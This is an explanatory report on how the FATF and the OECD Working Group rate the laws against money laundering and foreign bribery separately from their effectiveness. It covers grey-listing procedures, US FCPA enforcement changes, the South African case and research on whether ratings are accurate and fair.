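Until 2013, FATF assessors gave each Recommendation a single rating that mixed the quality of the law with how well it worked, so a country could do well mainly by passing laws. The methodology adopted that year separated the two, so a government could no longer offset weak results with good laws. The FATF says it emphasizes effectiveness to make sure that countries use the laws they pass.

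Assessors now rate effectiveness on 11 "immediate outcomes". The 2013 version of the outcomes, in brief, is as follows.

| Outcome | What should be happening |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk and policy | The government understands its risks and coordinates its response |
| 2. International cooperation | Authorities exchange information and evidence with other countries |
| 3. Supervision | Supervisors check that banks and other covered businesses follow the rules |
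| 4. Prevention | Those businesses check customers, keep records and report suspicions |
| 5. Companies and trusts | Criminals cannot hide behind them, and authorities can find the real owners |
| 6. Financial intelligence | Investigators use the reports that businesses send them |
| 7. Money laundering cases | Authorities investigate, prosecute and punish launderers |
| 8. Confiscation | Authorities take away the proceeds of crime |
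| 9. Terrorist financing cases | Authorities investigate, prosecute and punish those who finance terrorism |
| 10. Terrorist funds | Terrorists cannot raise, move or use money, including through charities |
| 11. Proliferation | People under UN sanctions over weapons of mass destruction cannot raise, move or use money |

For the current round, the FATF regrouped outcomes 3 and 4 by sector. Outcome 3 now covers both the supervision and the conduct of financial and crypto firms, and outcome 4 covers both for businesses such as casinos and law firms.

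Each outcome has a set of core issues. For outcome 7, assessors ask how well the authorities find cases, whether the cases match the country's main risks, and whether prosecutors pursue different kinds of laundering. They also ask whether the punishments deter offenders, and what the authorities do when they cannot get a conviction. The evidence includes statistics, examples of completed cases, and interviews with officials and private firms during the visit.

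The question about risks prevents a country from scoring well on volume alone. Suppose a country convicts 500 people a year, nearly all of them drug dealers who deposited their own drug money, while its main risk is foreign officials buying property with stolen money. Those convictions do little about the main risk. The FATF tells assessors to concentrate on the areas of highest risk because investigations and convictions are often easier in lower-risk areas.

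The assessors then choose one of four levels. "High" means that the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements, and "substantial" means that it needs moderate ones. "Moderate" means that it achieves the outcome to some extent but needs major improvements, and "low" means that it achieves the outcome hardly or not at all and needs fundamental changes. As with technical compliance, the burden of proof is on the country, so a country without cases has to show that its risk is low. That may be difficult for a small administration with few statistics.

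### How far results lag behind laws

The FATF (2022) compared ratings of laws with ratings of effectiveness for the 120 jurisdictions evaluated by the end of 2021. It found that 76% had satisfactory laws, but 97% had only low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector, and only 10% had effective supervision. Investigations and prosecutions remained rare in most countries, especially in complex or cross-border cases, and authorities recovered only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds.

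The clearest comparison between laws and their effectiveness concerns the ownership of companies and trusts, because the FATF gives figures for both. About 52% of the assessed jurisdictions had adequate laws, and 9% were substantially effective. Even if all the effective jurisdictions had adequate laws, about 43% had adequate laws but were not substantially effective.

Results were better where they depended mainly on the government's own analysis. More than 80% of FATF members were rated in the top two levels for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of countries that belonged only to the regional partner bodies. A finance ministry can commission a risk assessment, but outcome 4 depends on thousands of estate agents and accountants changing how they treat clients. The FATF found that these smaller, non-financial businesses generally understood their risks poorly.

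The way the FATF compiled the figures exaggerates the gap. It updated the technical ratings with later follow-up reports where it could, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, some of them several years old. Countries therefore got credit for laws passed after an evaluation but none for enforcement that improved after it. The pass mark for effectiveness was, if anything, more lenient than the one for laws, so it does not explain the gap. A country can be rated "substantially" effective while needing moderate improvements, whereas a "largely compliant" law can have only minor shortcomings. The real gap is probably large, but the stocktake does not show its exact size.

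Later ratings show a similar pattern. In 2024 the FATF rated India compliant or largely compliant on 37 of the 40 Recommendations but only moderately effective at prosecuting money laundering, partly because of a court backlog. Pakistan is a more extreme example. In 2022 the FATF found that it had met all 34 points of an agreed action plan, yet the newspaper Dawn reported that it had reached even a moderate level on only one of the 11 effectiveness outcomes. Those ratings probably dated from a 2019 evaluation, so they may not have reflected Pakistan's later progress.

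### Countries that have never punished foreign bribery

The OECD's Working Group does not rate effectiveness, but it collects enforcement figures from its members. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), 16 of the 46 parties had reported no convictions or sanctions for foreign bribery, whether criminal, administrative or civil, by the end of 2024. Together, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings since 1999. The OECD has since published an edition with figures to the end of 2025.

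The OECD does not say how many of the 16 have adequate statutes. Some of their laws have serious faults, and some of these countries joined the Convention long after 1999. But Bonucci and Daniel consider most parties' laws broadly consistent with the Convention, so bad drafting is unlikely to explain all 16 cases.

A record of no sanctions is more suspicious in a large economy than in a small one. If the 1,067 criminal sanctions had been spread across the parties in proportion to their exports, a country with 0.1% of the group's exports would have had about one sanction in 26 years on average. If cases arose independently, it would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. A country with 2% would have averaged about 21, so a record of none would be hard to attribute to chance. The calculation is crude, because one investigation can lead to several convictions and some exports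 carry more risk than others, but it shows why the Working Group cannot treat all countries with no sanctions alike.

Belgium has rarely used its bribery law. Since its review in 2013, it has extended the time limit for bribery cases, widened the liability of companies and made it easier to prosecute bribery abroad, according to Belga News Agency. In the same period it convicted five individuals and sanctioned no companies. The Working Group concluded in March 2025 that Belgian companies lacked sufficient incentives to set up anti-corruption programmes, MLex (2025) reported. That makes it hard to believe that the low number of convictions and lack of company sanctions are due to the reforms deterring bribery.

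Much of the growth in the totals since 2021 came from action against companies, which the OECD links to wider use of settlements without a trial. A settlement can bring in a large penalty without testing whether the statute's wording would hold up in court. Meanwhile, the parties imposed about 22 new criminal sanctions a year on individuals between 2022 and 2024, down from about 30 a year before that, so the slowdown began before the country most closely associated with these cases changed its policy.

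### The United States: the same statute, a different policy

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials, dates from 1977, twenty years before the OECD Convention. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to review how prosecutors used the Act (White House, *Executive Order 14209*, 2025). Congress did not amend the Act, but for 180 days prosecutors were to open no new FCPA investigations or enforcement actions, apart from individual exceptions.

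The order argued that prosecutors had stretched the law too far and were punishing Americans for routine business practices in other countries. The administration thought this wasted prosecutors' time and made American companies less competitive. The order also said it affected national security, which it linked to American companies gaining advantages in critical minerals, deep-water ports and other infrastructure.

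The review ended early when the U.S. Department of Justice issued its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) on 9 June. Prosecutors must now consider whether the bribery is connected to drug cartels or other criminal organisations, whether identifiable American companies lost business because of it, and whether it threatens national security. They should not pursue small business courtesies, and should consider whether a foreign authority could take the case instead. A senior official must approve every new investigation.

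The number of cases fell sharply. In *FCPA Year-in-Review*, Parker, Holtmeier and colleagues (2026) counted seven Justice Department actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, and none by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act against listed companies. That was the lowest level of enforcement since their law firm began counting in 2010. The commission had still brought no new FCPA action by mid-July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). In May 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a case over an alleged bribery scheme in India. It later told the judge that the FCPA charges no longer fitted its priorities and that the related securities charges were not viable.

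Enforcement did not stop, however. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) records several trial convictions in 2025 and the first indictment of a corporation in 15 years. In July 2026 an agricultural company agreed to pay a penalty of about $9.8 million over alleged bribes to Mexican officials. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that two former executives pleaded guilty in October.

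Critics dispute the reasoning and the results. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* found the competitiveness argument ironic, because US officials in the 1990s had urged other countries to adopt similar laws on the grounds that common rules would be good for American business. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of sanctions have weakened American enforcement and global leadership. The OECD (2025) reports that other parties raised concerns at the Working Group's March 2025 meeting about what the order could mean for the Convention.

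Their concern has a basis in Article 5 of the Convention, which bars economic and diplomatic interests from influencing foreign bribery cases. The administration can reply that every prosecutor sets priorities and that it has instructed prosecutors in its guidelines not to focus on a suspect's nationality. The Justice Department also argues that companies that pay bribes harm honest American competitors. But if prosecutors prefer cases in which an American company lost business, economic interest influences which cases they bring. Whether that breaches Article 5 depends on whether the article covers general priorities as well as decisions about individual suspects.

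A reviewer who graded only the statute would have given the United States the same mark before and after the order. Counting convictions would have revealed the change only slowly, because cases take years. One of the executives who pleaded guilty in October 2026 had faced charges that the Justice Department announced in 2013. New investigations would show a change sooner, but the government had released no figures on how many investigations it had dropped, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025).

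### Asking for an anonymous company

Governments supply much of the evidence in these reviews. *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes how three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, gathered their own by posing as customers. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in over 180 countries. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company and as much confidentiality as possible. Under the FATF's standards, such firms should find out who the customer really is.

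The researchers counted a firm as compliant if it asked for certified copies of identity documents, partly compliant if it accepted uncertified copies, and non-compliant if it asked for no identity document.

The researchers also varied the emails. In the basic version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with a reputation for honesty, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions mentioned the international rules, offered extra money for secrecy, or came from someone whose nationality and work suggested corruption or the financing of terrorism. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could attribute systematic differences in the replies to the wording of the email.

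Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey complied much more often than firms in wealthy OECD countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

In the United States and Britain, a bad law was a better guide to conduct than a good one. US law at the time did not require these firms to identify a company's owners, and in 2006 the FATF had given the United States its lowest rating on company ownership, so lax replies were to be expected. British regulations did require company formation agents to check their customers, but the British firms were lax as well.

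The experiment has limits. Many firms never answered, which could mean either that they were cautious or that they had too many emails to answer. The researchers did not form the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The emails also predate the FATF's current ownership rules. But the firms did not know they were being assessed, whereas a bank that meets FATF assessors has months to prepare.

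### Why the text still needs its own grade

Good laws often go unused, but reviewers still have reason to grade the laws as well as the results, mainly because officials cannot lawfully use a power they do not have. The FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022) acknowledges that many countries' measures are not yet effective, but calls technical compliance fundamentally important to an effective system.

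In Italy, for example, prosecutors had up to 15 years to bring a foreign bribery case against an individual but only five to bring one against a company. The Working Group found that many cases had run out of time, according to the National Law Review. In one, individuals faced prosecution while the charges against their company had expired. A reviewer who looked only at results would have seen few penalties for companies and might have recommended more training for prosecutors, which would not have extended the deadline. Similarly, the Working Group criticised Türkiye in July 2026 because its courts had no power to fine individuals for foreign bribery, a gap that judges cannot fix themselves.

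A statute also remains in force after a government that neglected it leaves office. Alexander Kramer, a former assistant chief of the Justice Department's FCPA unit, told the International Bar Association that the pause did not make the Act any less valid. US prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a later administration could still prosecute some of the bribes paid during the pause. If Congress had repealed the Act, no later prosecutor could charge anyone under it for a bribe paid after the repeal.

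Another reason is that reviewers in a new regime may have only the text of the law to grade for several years, because no authority will have had time to build up a record of cases.

But a separate grade for a law's text gives governments an easier target. The FATF complained in 2022 that many countries still took a "tick box" approach, adopting laws and regulations without focusing on results. A minister can announce a new statute within a year, whereas better investigations may take a decade and produce embarrassing cases. The FATF responds by publishing both sets of ratings and emphasising effectiveness, which at least makes it harder to present a new statute as a complete success.

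Averaging the two grades would be worse than publishing either alone, because it would hide what a country needs to do. Italy could fix its time limit only by changing the law. Belgium had already changed much of its law, and the Working Group urged it to put more resources into investigations.

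## What follows from a bad grade: grey-listing and milder responses

The OECD's Working Group could urge Belgium to put more resources into bribery investigations, but it had no penalty ready if Belgium did nothing. The FATF has something closer to a penalty, a public list that outsiders call the grey list. It is updated three times a year and names countries with serious weaknesses in their defences against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. According to FATF (2026), these countries have committed to fix the weaknesses by agreed dates and accept increased monitoring until they do. Banks and investors read the list, and fear of their reaction gives a finance ministry a reason to act that a critical report may not.

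### How a country qualifies

The FATF's October 2024 procedures, which it amended again in June 2026, set two levels of response to a poor mutual evaluation. A country with fairly bad ratings goes into enhanced follow-up, as Belgium did. A country with much worse ratings goes to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that handles grey-listing. A country needs to meet only one condition in a column to receive that response.

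| What assessors rated | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the Review Group |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, all 40 Recommendations | 5 or more partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 or more partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Laws, six core Recommendations | 1 partially compliant | 3 or more partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Effectiveness, 11 outcomes | 6 or more moderate, or 1 low | 9 or more moderate or low, with at least 2 low; or 6 or more low |

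The six core Recommendations cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping, and reports of suspicious transactions.

In the May 2026 ratings table, Belgium had seven low ratings for its laws, fewer than half the number needed for referral, and none of the other six countries had more than four. Countries like these are unlikely to be grey-listed for the number of gaps in their laws. But a country with the top rating on all 40 Recommendations would still qualify for referral if assessors rated it low on six of the 11 effectiveness outcomes.

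A country can also come under review without a bad evaluation. Any government in the FATF's network can nominate another for review if it has direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem, for instance that the country has severely weakened its law since its last evaluation or consistently fails to cooperate with foreign investigators. The FATF also reviews countries that stay outside its network or don't publish their evaluation reports on time, so a government can't avoid review by refusing to be evaluated.

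### Why small economies often escape

Bad ratings alone do not make a country a candidate for listing. The Review Group gives priority to FATF members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits) exceeds $10 billion. That threshold was $5 billion in the previous round (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025).

The other countries go into a pool. Their regional body follows their progress, and the FATF does not name them publicly. But the Review Group looks at the risks in each pool country before every plenary and can start an active review at any time.

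The FATF made these changes to take pressure off the poorest countries, and expected them to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the current round (FATF 2024). As a result, two countries with identical grades can be treated very differently. That is defensible if the aim is to protect the international financial system, because a weak law in a large banking centre exposes more people. It is harder to defend as a judgement on the laws themselves. Also, a launderer who needs only one country with lax rules may choose a small one.

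The FATF has stated its special rule for least developed countries, a United Nations category, in two different ways. In its announcement, it said it would not give these countries priority unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. Under the October 2024 procedures, however, a least developed country above the $10 billion threshold goes into the pool only if the Review Group agrees by consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. On that wording, one delegation's objection could keep such a country under active review.

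### From observation to removal

A country under active review first gets an observation period, normally 12 months and generally two years for a least developed country. During this period it works through the Key Recommended Actions from its evaluation and does not appear on any list. At the end, the country reports to a Joint Group, a panel of reviewers who follow a set of countries. The panel judges whether the country has addressed each action fully, largely, partly or not at all. If it has fully or largely addressed all of them, it leaves the process without being grey-listed.

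Otherwise the Joint Group consults the government and draws up a revised plan with a deadline for each action. The FATF then asks for a high-level political commitment, usually from a minister. Once the plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF names the country publicly. The country has in a sense agreed to be grey-listed, though refusing would have led to a worse outcome.

An ally has limited power to protect a country at this stage. If the Joint Group has agreed on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus, so one ally cannot rewrite it alone. But the FATF also needs consensus to adopt any public statement, so a determined ally still has some leverage.

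A listed country normally reports at every second plenary, or about every eight months. If it has missed the deadlines for most of its actions, it must report at every plenary. As in the original evaluation, bills earn no credit. A law must be in force by the country's deadline for submitting information, with a narrow exception for enacted laws that will take effect by the plenary.

When the Review Group thinks a country has completed its plan, it sends a team of at least five people, normally for two days. The team meets a minister, officials and private firms to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. The Review Group decides at its next meeting whether the country is ready to leave the grey list. FATF reported that Algeria and Namibia came off the list in June 2026 after such visits.

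Removal from the grey list depends on the action plan, so a country that has finished its plan may still have weak results elsewhere, as Pakistan's ratings suggested in 2022. Under the FATF's procedures, removal means that the country has made significant progress and is no longer subject to the formal process. The Reuters report *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) used stronger wording, calling removal a "clean bill of health".

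### The grey list and the call for action

The FATF has a separate list of "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", often called the black list. A country can move onto it by refusing to commit to a plan or by making too little progress. The FATF first asks other countries to have their banks check customers and transactions more closely, in proportion to the risk, which is known as enhanced due diligence. If that fails, it can call for countermeasures, or harsher restrictions on business with the listed country.

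The positions after the plenary of 30 October 2026 were as follows.

| Status | Countries and territories | What the FATF asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Increased monitoring (grey list) | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | No general call for enhanced checks |
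| Call for action | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence |
| Call for action | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures |

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. In October the FATF removed four and added none. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had been on the list for four years, Bulgaria for three, Monaco for two years and four months, and Côte d'Ivoire for two years, according to dates in a Taiwanese report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). Their average time on the list was just under three years, much longer than it usually takes to pass a statute. This average excludes countries still on the list.

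Vietnam is one of those. The deadlines for all ten actions in its plan passed in May 2025, and the FATF expressed serious concern at the delay. If the FATF sees no concrete improvement by February 2027, it will consider its next step, which under its procedures could be a call for enhanced due diligence. Myanmar has the same deadline, after which the FATF may move to countermeasures.

None of the seven countries in the May ratings table is on the grey list, so the FATF almost certainly listed the countries now on it under the earlier rules. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, all least developed countries, are still on the list. It is too early to tell whether the FATF's forecast for poor countries will come true.

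National governments decide the legal consequences of a listing, and they can change those consequences while the list stays the same. British rules used to require enhanced checks on business with "high risk third countries", which included those on the grey list. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 the automatic duty has covered only countries subject to a call for action. British firms must still apply enhanced checks where they find a high risk, and they may take a country's weaknesses into account. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that the US Treasury's financial crime bureau told institutions in October to consider the FATF's view of listed countries when they review their own policies. In both countries, much now depends on what individual banks decide.

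A bank may decide to drop customers from a listed country altogether, which can hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

### South Africa: new statutes, then the list

South Africa is a useful test of how much new legislation can help a country after a bad evaluation. Its 2021 evaluation found serious weaknesses in both its laws and how it applied them. At the end of 2022, with little time left to improve, parliament passed two amending acts. One changed several statutes, including those on companies, trusts and non-profit organisations, partly so that the authorities could find out who really owned a company or controlled a trust. The other revised the law on terrorism and its financing.

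The FATF put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 anyway, about two months later.

South Africa was listed even though it had just done much of what the evaluation asked, because the decision did not depend on legal texts alone. A statute that has been in force for a few weeks can't have produced a record of cases. South Africa had promised further work on supervision, ownership information, and the investigation and prosecution of serious money laundering and terrorist financing. The actions on investigations and prosecutions were among the last it completed. It left the list in October 2025, two years and eight months after joining it.

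The current rules would probably lead to the same result. After the observation period, reviewers look at the actions linked to every outcome rated low or moderate, and at gaps in the six core Recommendations. New legislation can close legal gaps fairly quickly, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the new powers.

Critics of the FATF could fairly say that the listing punished South Africa for being slow rather than unwilling. If parliament had passed the acts early in 2022, officials would have had most of a year to apply them before the decision. But the process is meant to work this way, because a government that expects reviewers to look for results has a reason to legislate early.

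The cause of the reforms is less clear. South Africa passed the acts before it was listed, so the listing cannot have caused them, though the threat of it may have. The country also had its own reasons to act, after a long public inquiry into state corruption. The later improvement in investigations is consistent with listing having worked, but almost as consistent with prosecutors slowly recovering from the years of corruption, in which case they would have brought more cases anyway.

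### Do listings change laws and money flows?

Studies of many countries should be able to separate these explanations better than one case can. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were faster than unlisted ones to criminalise the financing of terrorism in line with the FATF's standard. She argued that governments were reacting largely to how they expected banks and investors to respond. This is the most direct evidence that the list changes statutes, but it concerns a single offence, which a parliament can add in a short act.

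In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing causes a large fall in capital flowing into emerging and developing economies. Because many other things affect investment, they used machine learning to choose which economic and political factors to control for. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found more mixed results using records of payments sent through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Listed countries received somewhat fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change.

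Some studies of grey-listing measure capital flows and others count payments, so their findings don't flatly contradict each other. An investor who cancels one large project can noticeably reduce a country's capital inflows while removing only a handful of payments, and a bank can turn away hundreds of small transfers with little effect on the national accounts. The studies also cover different countries and years. Still, a finance minister who read only the work on capital flows would expect grey-listing to be a severe economic shock, while one who read only the work on payments might expect a nuisance.

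All three studies face the same difficulty. The FATF lists countries with bad ratings rather than choosing at random, and whatever made the ratings bad may also affect the outcome. For example, a country with an unstable government and failing banks may do badly in its evaluation and lose investors in the same year. A researcher who made a simple comparison would then attribute the loss of investors to the list. Controlling for instability helps only if the researcher can measure it well enough.

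A made-up example shows the problem for laws. Suppose 20 countries on the list and 20 off it all lack an offence of terrorist financing. Within two years, 12 of the listed countries have passed one, three times as many as the four unlisted countries that have. If six of the 12 already had bills before parliament when the FATF listed them, much of that difference existed before the listing. The FATF's process may still have prompted those bills during the observation period, but they may equally have been part of reforms the governments had planned for years.

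The threat of listing can also make studies underestimate the grey list's effect. A country that avoids listing by fixing its law during the observation period is counted in the unlisted group, where its new statute makes listing look less effective. South Africa's acts would count as reforms made before listing. If the threat prompts most reforms, a study that compares countries before and after listing will miss most of what the grey list achieves.

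Timing also complicates research on the financial effects of grey-listing. Evaluations become public well before a listing decision, and the Basel Institute on Governance says that grey-listing rarely surprises the authorities but is harder for banks and donors to predict. Some investors may therefore leave when the evaluation is published and others only when the country is listed, in which case the change around the listing date would capture only part of the reaction.

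The $10 billion threshold may allow a better comparison. Two middle-income countries outside the FATF with equally bad ratings, one with broad money of $9.5 billion and the other with $10.5 billion, should be alike in most respects, but only the larger one goes straight into active review. If countries just above the threshold reformed faster than those just below it, the review would be a likely cause. Comparing countries with 14 and 15 low ratings would be less convincing, because governments know what a fifteenth would mean and may argue hard over a borderline grade. However, few countries will fall close to the money threshold in any round, and the Review Group can pull a country out of the pool if it looks risky.

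The current evidence makes it reasonable to believe that countries legislate faster when they are listed or might be. It is plausible, but less settled, that listing reduces investment in those countries. None of these three studies measures whether listing reduces money laundering.

### Milder responses

The FATF has a milder procedure for its own members whose ratings are bad but not bad enough for referral. If a member in enhanced follow-up, such as Belgium, has not fully or largely addressed all its key actions when it reports back, the FATF sends a high-level mission to meet ministers within six months. If that fails, the FATF can issue a formal statement that the country falls short of its standards, and the plenary can ask the FATF's president to raise the question of suspending the country's membership.

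The OECD's Working Group relies mainly on milder measures. It can ask for extra reports, repeat a review, issue a public statement or send a mission to see ministers. Under the OECD's Phase 4 guide, it can consider a repeat review if a country has implemented the Convention badly, or if attendance at the visit left examiners unable to reach a judgement. A ministry therefore gains little by keeping awkward witnesses away. The Group has no list that banks routinely use in their checks, though its 2008 warning about British companies relied on a similar mechanism.

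Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, used an online survey with 74 observations and 17 interviews to study how state delegates and OECD officials in the Working Group think its reviews affect governments. Jongen looked at three ways a review might work: by making a country's performance visible, by putting pressure on the country, and by helping officials learn from one another.

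Participants thought the reviews did all three well. They were less convinced that this led governments to comply, which Jongen defines as opening investigations, prosecuting and imposing penalties. Political will was crucial. A review can show a willing government how to act and give its officials an argument to use at home, but without that will, even a well-run review may do little more than accurately record that the government has not acted.

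Jongen explains that the study measures perceptions because a review's effect is hard to isolate. A government that follows a recommendation may have planned to do so anyway, and several other bodies may have been urging the same reform. The participants know the process from the inside but have an interest in believing that their work matters, so their doubts are more persuasive than their praise. Jongen chose the Working Group partly because it is a demanding review body. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, has called it the "gold standard of monitoring". If reviews struggle to change enforcement there, weaker ones probably do too.

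There is some evidence that the Convention itself affects companies. Jongen cites a survey experiment in Vietnam by Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky, who found less bribery among multinationals subject to the Convention than among those from countries outside it. The level of bribery is a more direct measure of whether the Convention works than a count of laws, although the two groups of companies may also differ in other ways.

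Participants' doubts about enforcement may not apply as strongly to legislation, which is quicker to produce and easier for reviewers to see. Peer pressure might therefore do more to change how a law is written than how it is enforced. Argentina's quick amendment of its bribery offence fits that idea, but the UK's eight-year delay does not.

### Which response suits which failure

The right response depends on why a country has a bad law. Jongen sets out three schools of thought. On the first view, governments weigh the advantages and disadvantages of complying, so reviewers should expose failures and attach consequences to them. On the second, governments mostly mean to comply but lack money and expertise or misunderstand their duties, so penalties can be useless or harmful. The third emphasizes legitimacy and persuasion, since officials who meet regularly with their peers may come to see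 the rule as right. Jongen treats these views as complementary, and governments probably fit more than one description.

The grey list draws mainly on the first view, as CITES trade suspensions do, while the OPCW's help with drafting follows the second. But the FATF also makes some use of the second view. Its reviewers advise a listed country on where to spend limited resources, and the observation period gives a willing government time to fix its problems in private. Least developed countries get a longer period, which recognizes that some states are slow because they are poor.

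The order of these responses matters as well as the mix. If reviewers offer help first and keep a public listing in reserve, they can learn why a government has fallen short from how it reacts. A government that accepts drafting advice and then passes the law lacked capacity, while one that has the lawyers and the money but misses every deadline probably has other priorities.

The FATF's grey list, though, does not separate countries that are short of money from the rest. South Sudan and Kuwait are both on it today, and a shortage of money can hardly explain Kuwait's listing.

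## Whether the grades are accurate and fair

A country can lose investors if the FATF puts it on the grey list, so it matters whether the grades behind the list are right. Most of the published criticism concerns the FATF, whose grades have the most serious consequences. Critics say these grades vary with the assessors, rest on weak evidence, favour powerful states and push governments into passing bad laws.

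### Would another team give the same grade?

The obvious way to test FATF ratings is to have two teams rate the same law independently. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the FATF does not appear to publish how often its quality reviews change a draft rating.

Anyone who ran the test would have to allow for agreement by chance. In the FATF's May 2026 table, 43% of the ratings were "compliant" and 51% "largely compliant". Two teams that assigned grades at random in these proportions would agree on about 44% of the Recommendations. If real teams agreed on 75%, that would be only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

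EU law allows a crude version of the test. Austria, Italy and Latvia apply the same EU regulation to crypto firms, and a different body led each country's evaluation. All three countries were rated largely compliant on Recommendation 15, which is mildly encouraging. But if each team gave this grade half the time, all three would give it by chance about one time in eight. The Recommendation also covers national measures, which differ between the countries.

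In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) studied the FATF's third round of evaluations, which ran from 2003 to 2012. They interviewed staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the FATF, examined four IMF assessments closely and visited three countries. Twelve bodies were using one standard method, but a large proportion of the assessors evaluated only one country, so they had little experience to draw on when deciding whether a gap was "minor" or "moderate".

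The FATF addresses this with common rules for every body that uses its method. Under its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2022), assessors must first complete a training course, and organisers should consider whether a team's members know the country's type of legal system. Secretariat staff advise the team on how earlier plenaries interpreted the standard. Regional bodies must review their drafts as rigorously as the FATF does, though they keep some flexibility over procedure. These rules should narrow the differences between teams, but no one can say by how much without a published test.

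A grade can also depend on how well a government prepares. A taskforce on the UK's next evaluation broadly agreed that the country's excellent 2018 result was better than anyone could have expected, and some members thought it was better than the UK deserved (paper reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2024). They credited months of preparation, which let officials give the assessors a coherent and persuasive account. Because the burden of proof is on the country, a government with staff to spare can score higher than one that has the same law but only a small ministry. Preparation probably matters less for technical compliance, where assessors can read the statute.

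### Do good grades mean less crime?

Halliday, Levi and Reuter argued that the FATF had never shown that countries following its standards were more likely to achieve its aims. It had relied on the plausible assumption that these countries would have less money laundering. This criticism is more basic because it would apply even if every team agreed on the grades.

The study found that assessors had little systematic data, and that the way they gathered evidence beyond the formal rules fell below professional standards of evaluation. Researchers could not even measure the proceeds of crime reliably. Some of the results also looked wrong, because very corrupt countries with huge illicit financial flows had received ratings on core Recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries. Assessments of Cyprus had not conveyed the scale of the illegal money there, which had apparently been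 an open secret for years.

The FATF changed its method during the study. Assessors now rate effectiveness separately, and the FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* calls this the main component of an evaluation. Halliday and colleagues welcomed this change and the more precise objectives in the 2013 methodology, and credited the IMF with helping to achieve both. They also warned that the objectives were still too vague for anyone to assess outcomes, and that most countries were unlikely to have adequate data in the foreseeable future. No international organisation had made a substantial effort to weigh the system's costs against its benefits.

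The UK's 2018 evaluation, under the new method, revived the argument. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British defence and security institute, noted in a comment published by RUSI that the country had earned top marks while remaining central to global laundering schemes. Keatinge thought this raised doubts about the evaluation's relevance. But the UK could deserve its marks and still be central to laundering, because London handles so much money that a lot of dirty money could get through good controls. FATF assessors judge a country's measures against its risks and do not estimate how much criminal money passes through, so a bank that treats a high grade as a sign of clean money is misreading the grade.

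This criticism applies less to ratings of legal texts, because they cover only what the law says and a sceptic can check them against the statute. Nobody can tell from reading laws whether the standard itself reduces crime, which is a separate question.

### Do powerful states get off lightly?

In *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2021), Charles Littrell of the Central Bank of The Bahamas converted the FATF's ratings of 106 countries into numbers and ranked the countries twice, once for their laws and once for effectiveness. Countries that placed high in one ranking often placed low in the other.

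| Country or territory | Rank for laws | Rank for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7 | 74 |
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |
| Mauritius | 10 | 82 |

Littrell then looked for patterns among the 61 countries with white or black majorities. Small islands ranked about 33 places lower on effectiveness than their wealth, size and laws would predict. When the analysis also included race, the gap for small islands fell to about 20 places, and black-majority countries ranked 22 places lower than comparable white-majority ones. Race made no clear difference to the ratings of laws. Littrell finds this unsurprising, since assessors rate laws against detailed criteria and have more room for opinion when they rate effectiveness.

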